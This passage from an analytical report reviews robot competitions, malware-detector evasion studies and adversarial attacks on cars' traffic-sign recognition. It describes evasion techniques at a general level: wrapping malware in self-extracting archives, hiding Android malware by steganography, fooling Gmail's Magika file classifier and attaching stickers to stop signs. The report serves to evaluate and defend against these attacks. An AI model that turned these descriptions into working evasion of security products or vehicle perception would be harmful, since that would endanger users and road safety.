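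The champion, AiRLIHockey, won all 11 of its games. However, it collected between 54 and 78 penalty points in each, so it never met the organisers' standard for a deployable program during the tournament.

### On the real table

The organisers recorded two complete games between the top three programs on the real table, and AiRLIHockey was again the best. Liu and colleagues give no success rates or penalty counts for the hardware, so readers cannot compare it with the simulation scores above or calculate the gap between them.

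On the real robots, gathering measurements, computing a movement and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds in total, or two full steps of the control program. The simulator had no such delay, and none of the teams had trained their programs to handle it. A movement that is safe from one position may be unsafe if the robot has moved by the time it starts. The mallets also sometimes flipped over, and the scoring system registered goals that had not happened. Most of the actual goals followed a mistake in defending or controlling the puck, though some came from well-placed shots.

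To protect the arms, the organisers mounted each mallet on a gas spring and added a layer of software between each team's program and the motors. The software checked whether each movement would hit the table or its edges, and whether the arm could reach the requested speed. It also made small corrections to keep the mallet at the right height. If a command arrived late, the arm continued its previous movement for up to 80 milliseconds instead of jerking. If the mallet flipped, the software lifted it and returned the arm to its starting position. The games therefore tested the teams' programs together with the organisers' engineering, and a program that would have driven its mallet into the table without these precautions could look competent.

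Liu and colleagues conclude that their altered simulator closely predicts results on real hardware, but two recorded games between three programs are too little evidence for that, especially without scores. At most, the games suggest that the best program in simulation was also the best on the real table.

### Learned, planned and mixed methods

The winning program combined planning with learning. AiRLIHockey's team used simulated data to learn how the puck slides, bounces off walls and reacts to the mallet. The team couldn't calculate the best shot 50 times a second, so it calculated shots for many situations in advance and trained a neural network to find good angles quickly. An ordinary planning program then worked out how to move the mallet within the arm's limits. The system often chose shots off the side wall because the arm could strike harder that way.

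SpaceR relied much more on learning. Its program built a model of the game, practised inside that model and played against up to 25 earlier versions of itself. It received rewards only for goals and faults. Air-HocKIT used reinforcement learning for separate skills and measured how the arm's movements differed between the two simulators. The difference reached 1 cm, half the permitted error in the mallet's height, so the team adjusted its training simulator to match the other one.

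Liu and colleagues conclude that programs with built-in knowledge of robotics did better than purely data-driven ones. The results fit this conclusion, but the best teams also had more experience with robots, and few teams competed. The gap between AiRLIHockey and Air-HocKIT in the qualifying stage was also modest.

Learned controllers have also done much better on hardware since 2023. *Test Your Skills Against an AI Air Hockey Robot* describes a student project at the University of British Columbia (UBC) that trained a program entirely in simulation, then had it play a person on a real table without further tuning. The university's robot has beaten one former world champion 7–2 and lost 7–5 to another, according to CTV News' *UBC's AI air hockey robot takes on world champions and wins*. Robohub describes Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, which uses reinforcement learning and has played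 official matches against elite players. The 2023 ranking is therefore a poor guide to what learned controllers can do now, although neither robot has played against a planning-based program under equal conditions.

### Unfamiliar objects and layouts

An air hockey table looks the same in every game. The Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competition (RGMC), which began in 2016, varies the objects and their arrangement, and it ranks teams by what their physical robots do. Its eleventh edition took place in Vienna in June 2026 at ICRA, a leading robotics conference. It had four tracks:

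- **Handovers.** A volunteer picks up a container and hands it to the robot, which has to set it down upright at a target position.
- **Picking in clutter.** The robot moves a mixture of known and unknown objects from one transparent box to another. RGMC requires it to take them in a set order, so it may have to push other objects aside to find the next one.
- **Mobile manipulation.** The robot drives between workstations and assembles industrial parts.
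- **Cloud robotics.** Teams use the internet to control robots at KTH, a university in Stockholm, which push objects around and bend a flexible one into shape.

The handover track used six containers the teams had never seen, either empty or with unknown contents. CORSMAL's *Human-to-Robot Handovers*, the organisers' description of the track, rules out motion-capture systems and markers, so the robots had to rely on ordinary sensors such as cameras. Each robot got one attempt per test, under whatever lighting the hall had.

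*Tsinghua's Youth2Real team excels at ICRA 2026 robotics competitions* (Tsinghua University, 2026) reports that the team won both the handover and picking tracks. Five teams entered the cloud track. South China University of Technology (2026) reports that it came second, but the programme of *Reproducible Benchmarking of Robotic Grasping and Manipulation*, a workshop held that October, lists its team as the winner. The university is probably right, since it has no reason to understate its result. Scores from the 2026 finals do not seem to be public.

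*Human-to-Robot Handovers of Unknown Containers*, a blog post inviting teams to the 2026 track, reports scores from earlier handover contests. The best result in 2024 was 18 points out of 100. Nine teams had registered and three competed, on unfamiliar equipment and with little time to set it up. The same team won again in 2025 with 70 points. Its robot had clearly improved, but the team also knew by then what to expect at the venue, and one team's results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

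The rules may explain part of the gap between laboratory and venue results. Teams qualified for the 2026 finals by performing a set of handovers in their own laboratories, where CORSMAL let them repeat a failed handover if they reported it. With one retry, a robot that succeeds on 60% of attempts would complete 84% of handovers.

### Comparing teams with different robots

Giving every team the same robot is the simplest way to keep scores comparable. In the BARN Challenge, also at ICRA (2026), every team programs the same model of wheeled robot, with the same laser scanner and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The robot has to cross a space full of obstacles without a collision. The organisers supply 300 simulated courses, but the physical contest had only three. The cloud track of RGMC also uses shared robots, though a slow internet connection may affect some teams more than others.

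In the handover track, teams can bring their own robots or borrow one. A team from Prague, Shakey's Legacy, used an arm with touch sensors in its fingertips, while a team from Zagreb used a soft gripper. For the qualifying round, CORSMAL specified the cups, the table layout and the type of gripper, and had to approve any substitute cups.

The finals score measures only the outcome of each handover. As CORSMAL sets out, a successful handover earns

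w × (P + T + M) / 3

where w is the number of points available for that test. P measures placement and falls from 1 at the target to 0 at a distance of 50 cm. T measures time. It is 1 for anything up to one second, and then e^(−(t − 1)/5), where t is the time in seconds. M is 1 minus the change in the container's weight as a share of its weight before the handover. If a robot takes four seconds, places a cup 5 cm from the target and spills a tenth of its total weight, then P is 0.90, T is 0.55 and M is 0.90, so it earns 78% of the points. A dropped container earns nothing.

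The weight includes the container, so a robot loses few points for spills. If a 200-gram glass holds 50 grams of water and the robot spills all of it, M falls only to 0.8, and the team loses about 7% of the points. Cutting the time from four seconds to two gains 9%. A team could therefore score higher with a faster robot that empties every glass. The published rules contain two different sets of values for w and two different time limits, so it is unclear exactly how the organisers calculated the final scores.

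Competitions that measure outcomes can compare complete systems, but a better arm or gripper also raises a team's score, so the ranking doesn't show which team wrote the best software.

*Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo et al., 2026) describes a different approach, used at euROBIN, a 2024 contest in France with 15 different robots. Referees split each task into milestones, such as opening a dishwasher, and awarded points for each one a robot completed. They reduced the score if a person steered the robot or it collided with something. The contest encouraged sharing by awarding ten times as many points for a milestone if the team used a component that another team had built, though the team using it kept only three-quarters of those points. One robot could therefore score 7.5 times as much as another that performed identically. This is a reasonable way to encourage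 cooperation, but it makes the scores almost useless for judging how reliable a robot is.

### The ELSA robotics use case

ELSA's robotics use case is about robots that learn by interacting with people. PAL Robotics' *ELSA* lists the company, a robot manufacturer, as a partner and its TIAGo robot as the platform, but mentions no benchmark. The benchmark published under ELSA's name is KTH's federated-learning contest.

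The KTH contest runs in a simulator, with no physical contact, real delays or risk of injury, so a good score is weak evidence that TIAGo would work safely beside a person. PAL Robotics organised the mobile manipulation track of RGMC, a contest on physical robots, in 2026. That track is separate from ELSA.

### Disturbances, attackers and opponents

Neither the air hockey challenge nor RGMC includes anyone who tampers with a robot's sensors or instructions. No such attacker appears in ICRA's descriptions of its nine 2026 competitions either, although a smaller contest elsewhere may have had one. The nearest precedent among the driving contests is the AutoDriving CTF, in which players fed false GPS positions to simulated cars. According to CORSMAL, the rules of the handover track forbid the volunteer to help the robot or to make the container harder to reach.

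These contests therefore measure robustness to disturbance. In the air hockey simulator, the tracking system lost the puck at moments unrelated to the state of the game, which reduced success in defending by 18% on average. An attacker would hide the puck just as it approached the goal, and could probably do far more damage with the same number of missing measurements. The picking robots receive the order of objects as messages that imitate those of a factory control system. The contest tests whether a robot can follow the order, but nobody tries to forge it. A high score in either contest does not show that the robot would resist the kinds of attack that researchers have tried on robots in use.

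The opponent in air hockey is another kind of adversary. Unlike airflow or sensor noise, an opponent tries to beat the robot and can react to its moves. But an opponent has to follow the rules of the game, and its actions don't make the robot's sensors less accurate. An attacker corrupts the information the robot receives or its instructions, possibly in ways the designers never considered. Designers know the robot will face an opponent and can train it for one, as SpaceR did by having its program play against earlier versions of itself.

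A program's results also depend heavily on its opponent. In the second round of the tournament, Air-HocKIT beat AJoy 94–1 and lost to AiRLIHockey 4–0. Neither score measures how Air-HocKIT would cope with an opponent whose designers had studied it. Teams could not change their programs once a round had started, so they could not respond to what they saw during that round.

Human players can adapt during a game. Jacob Weissman, the former champion who beat the UBC robot, told CTV News that he had played in a livelier style than usual, which he thought made him harder to predict. This resembles an adaptive attack, except that he still had to score. An air hockey contest could test this weakness more systematically by giving teams a copy of the winning program and a few weeks to train an opponent against it.

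## Malware detectors outside the competitions

The malware contests test single models that classify files without running them. Antivirus products combine such models with other defences, and the criminals who attack these products are not bound by contest rules. Evidence from outside the contests comes mainly from trials of commercial products and from re-tests of published detectors on more realistic data.

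### Contest files on VirusTotal

After the 2020 Windows contest, Zoltan Balazs uploaded several versions of ten of its malicious files to VirusTotal. CUJO AI published the average share of antivirus engines that flagged each version:

| Version of the ten files | Average detection |
|---|---|
| Original | 79% |
| Contest winner's version | 62% |
| Original with junk sections added | 65% |
| Original inside a self-extracting archive | 53% |

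The contest's three detectors caught all of the originals and none of the winner's versions, whereas average detection on VirusTotal fell by only 17 percentage points. Adding junk sections, which takes little skill, lowered average detection by 14 points. Much of both drops may have occurred because any change to a file gives it a new digital fingerprint, so engines that recognise known files by their fingerprints no longer find a match.

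The most effective method needed no knowledge of machine learning. Balazs put each file in a self-extracting archive, an ordinary program that unpacks its contents when someone opens it. He intended this for products, such as mail gateways, that examine a file but never run it. Antivirus software on a computer can still catch the malware when the archive unpacks it.

The average covers only ten files, so if detection of one file fell from 80% to 20%, the average would drop by 6 points, twice the difference between the winner's versions and the junk sections. VirusTotal also runs reduced versions of the engines, which usually lack the full products' monitoring of running programs. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many infections the products would have prevented. Some engines even flagged the winner's version of a file after missing the original.

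### Engines that adapt within days

Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues ran a larger trial in December 2024, described in *Challenging Antivirus against Elusive Android Malware over Time*. They took 140 malicious apps, ten for each year from 2011 to 2024, and made four altered versions of each. In one version they scrambled the code (obfuscation). In the other three they hid the malware inside a harmless number-guessing game, either compressed, encrypted or concealed in the game's images (steganography). They submitted all 700 apps, including the originals, to VirusTotal's 79 engines and repeated the test every two days, five times in all.

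With 140 apps and 79 engines, each row of the table covers 11,060 verdicts.

| Version | Detected on first day | After two days | After eight days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.4% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Obfuscation | 18.2% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Compression | 5.8% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Encryption | 4.7% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Steganography | 3.2% | 6.0% | 6.3% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts. The paper gives 3.4% for encryption and 2.0% for steganography on the first day, which does not match its counts. Detection rates for the original malware are low, even though Dell'Orco and colleagues chose samples that more than 15 engines detected. This is probably because many of VirusTotal's engines are not designed for Android. The differences between rows and between days are more informative than the percentages themselves.

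Detection of compressed malware tripled in eight days, with nearly all the increase in the first two. In the Windows contests, an attacker could work for weeks against detectors that never changed. But vendors can respond within days only if they have the files. Uploading malware to VirusTotal gives them copies, so a criminal would try to avoid doing so.

Many of the new detections also relied on the wrong evidence. ESET's engine flagged every sample in all three repackaged forms, but for encryption and steganography it mostly recognised the loader, the code that unpacks the hidden app. It would have flagged a harmless app with the same loader. Earlier research had found that superficial changes to the loader were enough to avoid this kind of detection.

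By the end of the trial, four engines flagged the number-guessing game even when it contained no malware. When Dell'Orco and colleagues signed the game with a new developer key, only two engines still flagged it. They then signed an unrelated harmless app with the old key, and engines began to flag that app too. They point out that someone could damage a legitimate app's reputation by repeatedly submitting copies of it that contain malware.

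Malware detectors have long been vulnerable to obfuscation. *Light up that Droid!* (Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues, 2025) reviews three studies, which tested 10 antivirus programs in 2014, 13 in 2015 and 60 in 2018. In all three, obfuscated malware could evade many of the programs, with only a slight improvement from 2014 to 2015.

### Unrealistic dates and class ratios

Researchers who develop malware detectors often report much better results than these. In the years before 2019, scores of up to 99% were common enough that some people wondered whether Android malware detection was a solved problem. McFadden, Kan and colleagues, who include the developers of TESSERACT, explain in *Impact of "TESSERACT"* that the way researchers chose their test data had often inflated the scores. TESSERACT, which also supplies the drift measure in the Android contest, sets three rules for a fair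 test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app. Otherwise the detector learns from malware that did not yet exist at the time it is supposed to be working.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same time. If the malware dates from 2013 and the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can score well just by recognising outdated code.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use, which TESSERACT's developers estimated at 10% for Android apps.

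The third rule matters because F1 and the share of alarms that are correct both depend on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.86 if half of the test apps are malicious, but 0.71 if one in ten is.

TESSERACT had 415 citations by September 2024. McFadden and colleagues counted 27 citing papers that had corrected both the dates and the class ratio, 34 that had corrected only the dates, and 17 only the ratio.

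### Six published detectors on 18 data splits

Even studies that follow all three rules can give very different scores for the same detector. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tried to repeat published results on Android malware. They found 158 papers that proposed a machine-learning detector, but only 27 of the detectors had public code. They excluded two because those detectors have to run each app, and 15 of the remaining 25 needed major repairs to work. They chose six detectors, including DREBIN, from the ten that worked.

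Tegegn and Rubin collected 115,558 Google Play apps from AndroZoo, dated 2011 to 2023, half of them harmless and half malicious. A second collection combined 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare, a public malware archive, with harmless apps from AndroZoo. They kept only one version of each app and left out apps with doubtful labels. They then divided the collections into 18 overlapping four-year periods, and in each period trained the detectors on the first two years and tested them on the last two.

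Papers in this field typically report an F1 of around 95%. In the AndroZoo tests, the average F1 of the six detectors ranged from 65.1% to 93.5%, depending on the period. Reducing malware to one-tenth of the test apps lowered F1 by another 19.7% on average. Each detector beat the others on at least one measure in at least one period, so testing on a single period could make almost any of them look best.

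Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector, SIM, that looks only at an app's package names, the labels that programmers give to groups of code. Its F1 was on average only about 5% lower than that of DREBIN, the best of the six, and in one period SIM beat all of them. Package names probably help because malware authors reuse code without renaming it. But they can change the names without changing what the app does, so a detector can do nearly as well as the best in ordinary tests and still be very easy to evade.

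The detectors also became less effective as they aged. On AndroZoo apps, they caught an average of 80.3% of malware in the first test year and 67.4% in the second. The worst case was detectors trained on apps from 2014 and 2015, which caught 74.9% of malware in 2016 and 31.1% in 2017. Combining detectors would not have helped much in that period, because 73% of the apps misclassified by DREBIN or a second detector, RevealDroid, were misclassified by both.

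The strict selection of apps can leave out some that real detectors have to deal with. Keeping one app per package name can exclude repackaged malware, which often copies the name of a genuine app. Tegegn and Rubin also counted an app as harmless only if no antivirus engine flagged it, which leaves out harmless apps that tend to cause false alarms.

### Telling app stores apart

*The Illusion of Success* shows how much scores depend on the period. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) looked for other causes by comparing two well-known data sets of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years (2014 to 2018). Both data sets follow TESSERACT's rules, yet all five detectors tested scored higher on APIGraph. DREBIN's Area Under Time (AUT), the average of its F1 over a test period, was 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

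The source of the apps had a particularly large effect. Chow and colleagues trained and tested detectors on various combinations of apps from Google Play and other stores. The table shows DREBIN's results.

| Training apps | Test apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.776 |
| All from Google Play | All from other stores | 0.265 |
| Harmless from one source, malicious from the other | The same arrangement | 0.899 |
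| Harmless from one source, malicious from the other | The two sources swapped | 0.082 |

The fourth row shows that DREBIN's apparent best result, in the third row, came mostly from telling app stores apart. When the sources were swapped, it got almost everything wrong. APIGraph allows the same kind of shortcut, since nearly all of its harmless apps come from Google Play and most of its malware from VirusShare. Tegegn and Rubin's VirusShare collection does too. Its malicious apps average 7.3 MB and its harmless ones 17.5 MB, so file size alone separates them fairly well.

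Another factor is what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. On the Transcendent dataset, the AUT of the detector MalScan ranged from 0.42 to 0.83, depending on which year the training apps came from. They recommend testing on several successive periods and reporting the average and the spread.

They then built a data set that follows all of their recommendations, with 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, one-tenth of them malicious. On it, the best detector had an average AUT of 0.46 and DREBIN had 0.43. DREBIN scored 0.793 when it won the drift track of the 2025 Android contest. Labelling probably explains part of the gap, though the apps and training periods also differ. The contest counted an app as malicious if at least ten antivirus engines flagged it, while Chow and colleagues required only two.

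A threshold of two probably labels some harmless apps as malicious, which would make detectors look worse than they are. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two instead of 15, the AUT of their strongest detector over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. On Transcendent, however, changing the threshold made no statistically significant difference.

Few researchers have taken such problems into account. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware data sets and found that 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations. Even the 10% share of malware is uncertain, since the figure dates from 2019. Tegegn and Rubin cite an estimate of less than 1% for apps on Google Play, in which case a much larger proportion of alarms would be false.

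### Malware that every product missed at first

Most data sets consist largely of malware that antivirus products already recognise. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes some that the products had missed. It succeeds the data set used to train the Windows contests' baseline models, and covers 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents.

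EMBER2024's "challenge set" has 6,315 malicious files. None of VirusTotal's products flagged them at first, but at least five unrelated products did when the files were rescanned at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM model, the same type as the contests' baseline, on files outside the challenge set from the first 52 weeks and tested it on those from the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1%.

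For the challenge set they give a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarises how many of a detector's alarms are right as the detector is set to catch more and more malware, and a perfect detector scores 1. Results for a model trained on all file types were:

| Malicious files in the test | Share of test files that are malicious | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
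| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | about 1% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | about 2% | 0.572 |

This measure falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector recognises it equally well, so the first and last rows are not directly comparable. Malware was even rarer in the middle row's test, yet the model did much better there, so the challenge files must be harder to recognise. A model of this kind is therefore a weak backup for commercial products, which have trouble with the same files.

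The challenge set can't show how often products fail. Joyce and colleagues do not report what share of all new malware the products missed at first, and the set leaves out any malware that the products also missed at the second scan. A full product might also have stopped some of the files in the set once they started to run.

### What a complete product adds

Sotgiu and colleagues say the Android contest tests machine learning as a "first line of defense". Commercial products also have other defences, such as behavioural monitoring, which watches what a program does after it starts, including which files it changes and which servers it contacts. Disguising a file does not necessarily change this behaviour. Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe a 2018 comparison in which obfuscation reduced the accuracy of a detector that only read an app's files, but not the accuracy of one that observed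 the running app. However, monitoring takes more computing power, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment.

Products also use reputation data, such as who signed a file, where it came from and how many other computers have it. A newly altered file has no history, which can be a reason for caution. Reputation data can also cause false alarms, as when engines treated the harmless number-guessing game as suspicious because of its developer key.

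Updates and human analysts help with files that the automatic checks get wrong. A contest detector must classify every file, whereas a company can set doubtful ones aside for an analyst. TESSERACT can simulate this by letting a detector refuse to classify an app, and it reports how many apps the detector sets aside in each period. A rising number is a sign that the detector is out of date.

Extra layers can also introduce weaknesses. Gmail first compares attachments with known malware. It then uses a machine-learning model called Magika, along with simpler tools, to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika instead of the scanners. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90% of the time. Working with Gmail's researchers, they also showed that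 malware could get through the entire system after Magika had sent it to the wrong scanner.

The attack was easier because Google had published the exact model that Gmail was using. Nasr and colleagues then developed a more robust version of the model, which Gmail now uses. Even an attacker with ample resources could fool this version only 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. Before the attack, Magika had allowed Google to send 11% more files to specialised document scanners, and an ordinary accuracy test would have shown that benefit without revealing the vulnerability.

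Tests of complete products are a better guide for buyers than VirusTotal results. For example, MRG Effitas' *Android 360 Degree Assessment Programme* (2025) tests Android antivirus apps on malware found in circulation and on samples the testers made themselves.

### How real attackers work

The attack on Magika used gradients, but there is little sign that criminals do the same. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the paper, had the idea for the Windows contests.

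Their evidence comes from two main sources. In a conference talk, Apruzzese reported that the team had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved such calculations. The team also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites. The detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, and the team examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded it.

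Neither source can rule out more sophisticated attacks. Victims may not notice or report a successful evasion, in which case it would not appear in a public database. Choosing samples that a detector was uncertain about also leaves out attacks that made it confidently wrong, which is the goal of a good gradient-based attack.

Later authors have reached similar conclusions, though without much new evidence. Nasr and colleagues write that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to attack a deployed system, and give the usual explanation that an easier method nearly always exists. They consider Gmail an exception, because fooling the public Magika model took less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, also says there is no concrete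 evidence of real attackers using gradients, but bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese.

The malware itself provides more direct evidence of what malware authors do. In EMBER2024, 99,235 files, about 6% of the malicious ones, have labels naming a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs. The true share is probably higher, because the labels depend on what antivirus products happened to report. Dell'Orco and colleagues cite Necro, malware that turned up in popular Android apps in 2024, as an example of the growing use of steganography. Companies also told Chow and colleagues that they still see old malware in circulation years after it first appeared.

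These methods are closer to the carriers that won the Windows contests than to the Android contest's search program. A detector that performs badly against that program may still stop most of the malware it encounters today, as long as it can handle packing and repackaging.

That could change if sophisticated attacks become easier. Simple methods are popular because they take less effort, but automated attacks such as the one McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained in 2026 already need very little access to the detector.

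## Driving systems and robots outside the competitions

The attacks on the simulated driving programs TCP and NEAT showed that a car's other software can cancel out an attack that fools its perception model. Two studies of traffic signs suggest that tracking objects over time and remembering signs can have the same effect. However, crash records show that complete systems also fail without an attack, in ordinary glare, fog or dust.

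### From missed frames to a missed stop sign

Researchers who attack traffic-sign recognition usually measure how often a detector misses an altered sign in individual video frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether these misses would make the car fail to stop. They tested five combinations of object detectors and published attacks that put a printed pattern on a stop sign.

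They filmed the printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector recognised them. They then used these rates in a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator randomly dropped 60% of the detections at that distance. The simulated car used a path planner from Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

On average, the attacks made the detectors miss the sign about 45% of the time, and the most effective attack did so 71.2% of the time. But the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

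The 71.2% also overstates the pattern's effect, because it is an average over nine distance ranges and the detector, YOLO v2, detected no unaltered stop signs beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, an ordinary sign has an attack success rate of about 66%, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. The CVPR 2026 challenge has the same problem, since unaltered images received nearly half the winner's score.

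The attacks failed mainly because they worked best when the sign was far away. A car only has to detect the sign before coming within braking distance of it, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Under one of the attacks, the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away, in time for the car to brake.

### How tracking absorbs missed detections

Even good detectors miss an object in some frames, so driving systems track objects over time. A typical tracker creates a record of an object after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo's settings are four detections and six misses.

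Suppose a camera takes 20 frames per second and a detector misses a stop sign in 10 of 16 frames. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Frames | Scattered misses | Consecutive misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Seen; the tracker records the sign | Seen; the tracker records the sign |
| 5–9 | Missed | Missed |
| 10 | Seen; the count of misses returns to zero | Missed; after six misses, the tracker deletes the sign |
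| 11–14 | Missed | Missed |
| 15 | Missed | Seen |
| 16 | Seen | Seen, but two detections are too few to record the sign again |

The detector's score is the same in both cases, but only the second car forgets the sign.

If the detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 60%, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At 90%, the chance is 53%. If misses were independent, an attack would therefore have to work in nearly every frame to defeat the tracker. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that hides the sign in one frame will often hide it in the next. The simulator dropped detections at random, which probably made tracking look more protective than it is.

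Tracking can also help the attacker. If the pattern works from the moment the sign comes into view, the detector must detect the sign in four consecutive frames before the tracker records it. If it misses the sign in 60% of frames, the chance of detecting it in any given four consecutive frames is under 3%.

### Attacks that take braking into account

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's motion. Earlier researchers had optimised their patterns for all sign sizes equally, but a car approaching at a steady speed doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign's width in the image is

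s = Lf / D

where L is its real width, f the camera's focal length and D the distance. The sign grows slowly at first and quickly at the end, so the number of frames in which it has a given size is proportional to 1/s². A sign appears 40 pixels wide in about four times as many frames as it appears 80 pixels wide.

The new patterns gave each size its realistic share and left out distances at which the detector can't yet pick up the sign or the car is too close to brake in time. Across six combinations of attack and speed, the car ran the stop sign in 72% of runs on average, compared with none before. Correcting the sizes alone achieved 20%, and choosing the distances alone achieved 28%.

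With the YOLO v5 detector, the car ran the sign in 10% of trials at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

The original result of no violations also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph, stopping takes about 20 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). One of the older attacks never succeeded when the car braked hard, but when it braked gently, the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with another system's. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, and the detection rate for the altered sign fell from 88.2% of frames at 20 to 25 metres to 3.9% at 30 to 35 metres.

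The result did not hold for other objects either. An older attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%. The 2023 study therefore shows that single-frame scores poorly predict what a car will do, but it does not show that the older attacks were harmless. It also assumed that the attacker could inspect the detector's internals, which is rarely possible with a commercial car.

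### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Several of the same researchers then tried published attacks on real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars that read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. The cars were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not reveal which four they tested or how each one performed.

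One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers used three attack methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these were the only ones that had hidden physical signs from models other than those they were designed to fool. None of the inventors had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the methods. They designed each sticker to fool one of two public detectors and then tested it against the cars, which makes these transfer attacks.

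The researchers put the signs on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph, three times for each combination of car, sign, method and public detector. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars recognised every sign when it had no stickers.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
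|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The published transfer rates did not predict the results on the cars. FTE had the highest rate but failed on every car, although its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it. RP2 had the lowest rate, but one of its stickers worked in all three runs on one car. That car was therefore easier to fool, at least with this sticker, than the research models in the original paper.

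The two successful stickers hid stop signs from the same car, the one that recognises both kinds of sign. The overall success rate of 6.7% greatly understates the risk to that car's owner, because two of the six stop-sign stickers fooled the car every time and an attacker needs only one. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system, but the later tests suggest that such results often don't carry over to other cars.

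The study also ran each combination only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The study is good evidence that reliable attacks are uncommon, but it could easily have missed some unreliable ones.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate is generous because it includes all sales by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four. Different models from one brand may well use different cameras or software.

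### Cars that remember signs

The researchers also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its location, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object after three seconds at most.

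Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the sticker has to work throughout the approach. If the car recognises the sign for even a second, the attack fails. Memory has the opposite effect on a false sign, which only has to fool the car once. Suppose the approach has m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds on each with probability x. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

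hiding a real sign: xᵐ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of showing a false one is 97%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to six research models that the attacks were not designed for. The average success rate for hiding a stop sign was 39.1% in single frames, but 12.6% once they allowed for memory. A false-sign attack using the SIB method reached 64.2%. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, so the study does not show whether those cars are as vulnerable as the calculation suggests.

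As with the random misses in the simulator, treating the stretches as independent probably exaggerates the effect.

Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign stickers, while the car fooled by two of them had it. A simpler explanation is that the cars' models differ too much from the public detectors for the attacks to transfer. The researchers present memory only as a possible major factor, and they could not inspect the cars' systems to check. They could rule out help from digital maps because they tested on a car park roof, where no map shows signs.

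The low speed probably helped the cars as well. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. One second is enough to memorise a sign, so the cars had many more chances to do so on the roof than they would on a street. Some of the stickers that failed might work at normal speed.

### Crashes in poor visibility

Tracking and memory help only if the model detects an object at some point. In thick fog or strong glare, it may not detect the object until it is too late. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes of this kind involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise.

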